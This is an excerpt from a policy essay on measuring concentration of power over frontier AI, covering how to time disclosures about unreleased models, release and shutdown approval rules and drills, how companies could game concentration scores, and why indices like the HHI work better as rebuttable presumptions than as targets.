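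Disclosures about unreleased models carry greater risks. If a developer immediately published when its staff began using a model and how well it performed, thieves would know which laboratory to target and rivals would know when to speed up their work. A government testing body could instead receive the information at once and publish it six months later. However, a three-month gap would then close before the public learned of it, and only officials would have current figures. That would give them an advantage, which is a reason to let more than one institution see the data.

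The rules on who can release a model or switch it off are less sensitive. A company could publish which offices are involved and how many approvals they need, without naming people who could then be threatened or bribed. Regulators could also ask for a shutdown drill. A drill on a live service would interrupt service for customers, so a company might test one region or one copy at a time.

### The case against targets

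If governments rewarded companies for good scores, some would improve their scores without giving up any power. A cloud company could sell its data centres to a dozen investors and lease them back. Ownership would then look more dispersed in a count by legal owner, although the same company still decided what ran on the chips. Such arrangements need not be deceptive. Epoch AI notes that outside investors already own part of some AI companies' data centres, often through joint ventures, but it still credits the chips to the AI company.

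A real improvement in the score can also make people less safe. A government could bring more developers near the frontier by pressing the leading developers to publish their model weights, and then find that one of the models was good at designing weapons. Inspectors with a fixed budget would also have less time for each laboratory if there were more to supervise.

Companies can act together even when ownership is dispersed. Suppose ten developers each have 10% of the supply, so a customer loses access to more than half of it only if at least six refuse to serve them. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that a particular six all refuse is one in a million. If those six follow the same government order or private agreement, the chance could be as high as 10%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 1,000 in both cases because it depends only on market shares.

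Clustering would capture such coordination only if the analyst knew about it. Companies can also have common interests without a common owner. Cen and colleagues found that Microsoft invested in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that was a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI. Treating the four as unrelated could understate how likely they are to support one another in a dispute, although these links don't make them a single party.

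Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues do not want their index to reach zero, because some inequalities of power are desirable. For example, a government should have more regulatory power over a company than the company has over the government, and a safety officer should be able to stop a release alone.

These indicators would work better as rebuttable presumptions, like those in merger law, than as targets. For example, a regulator could open an investigation when the compute threshold index fell from 3 to 2. Investigators would then find out whether control had really changed, and whether the better remedy was more suppliers or stricter supervision of the existing ones.
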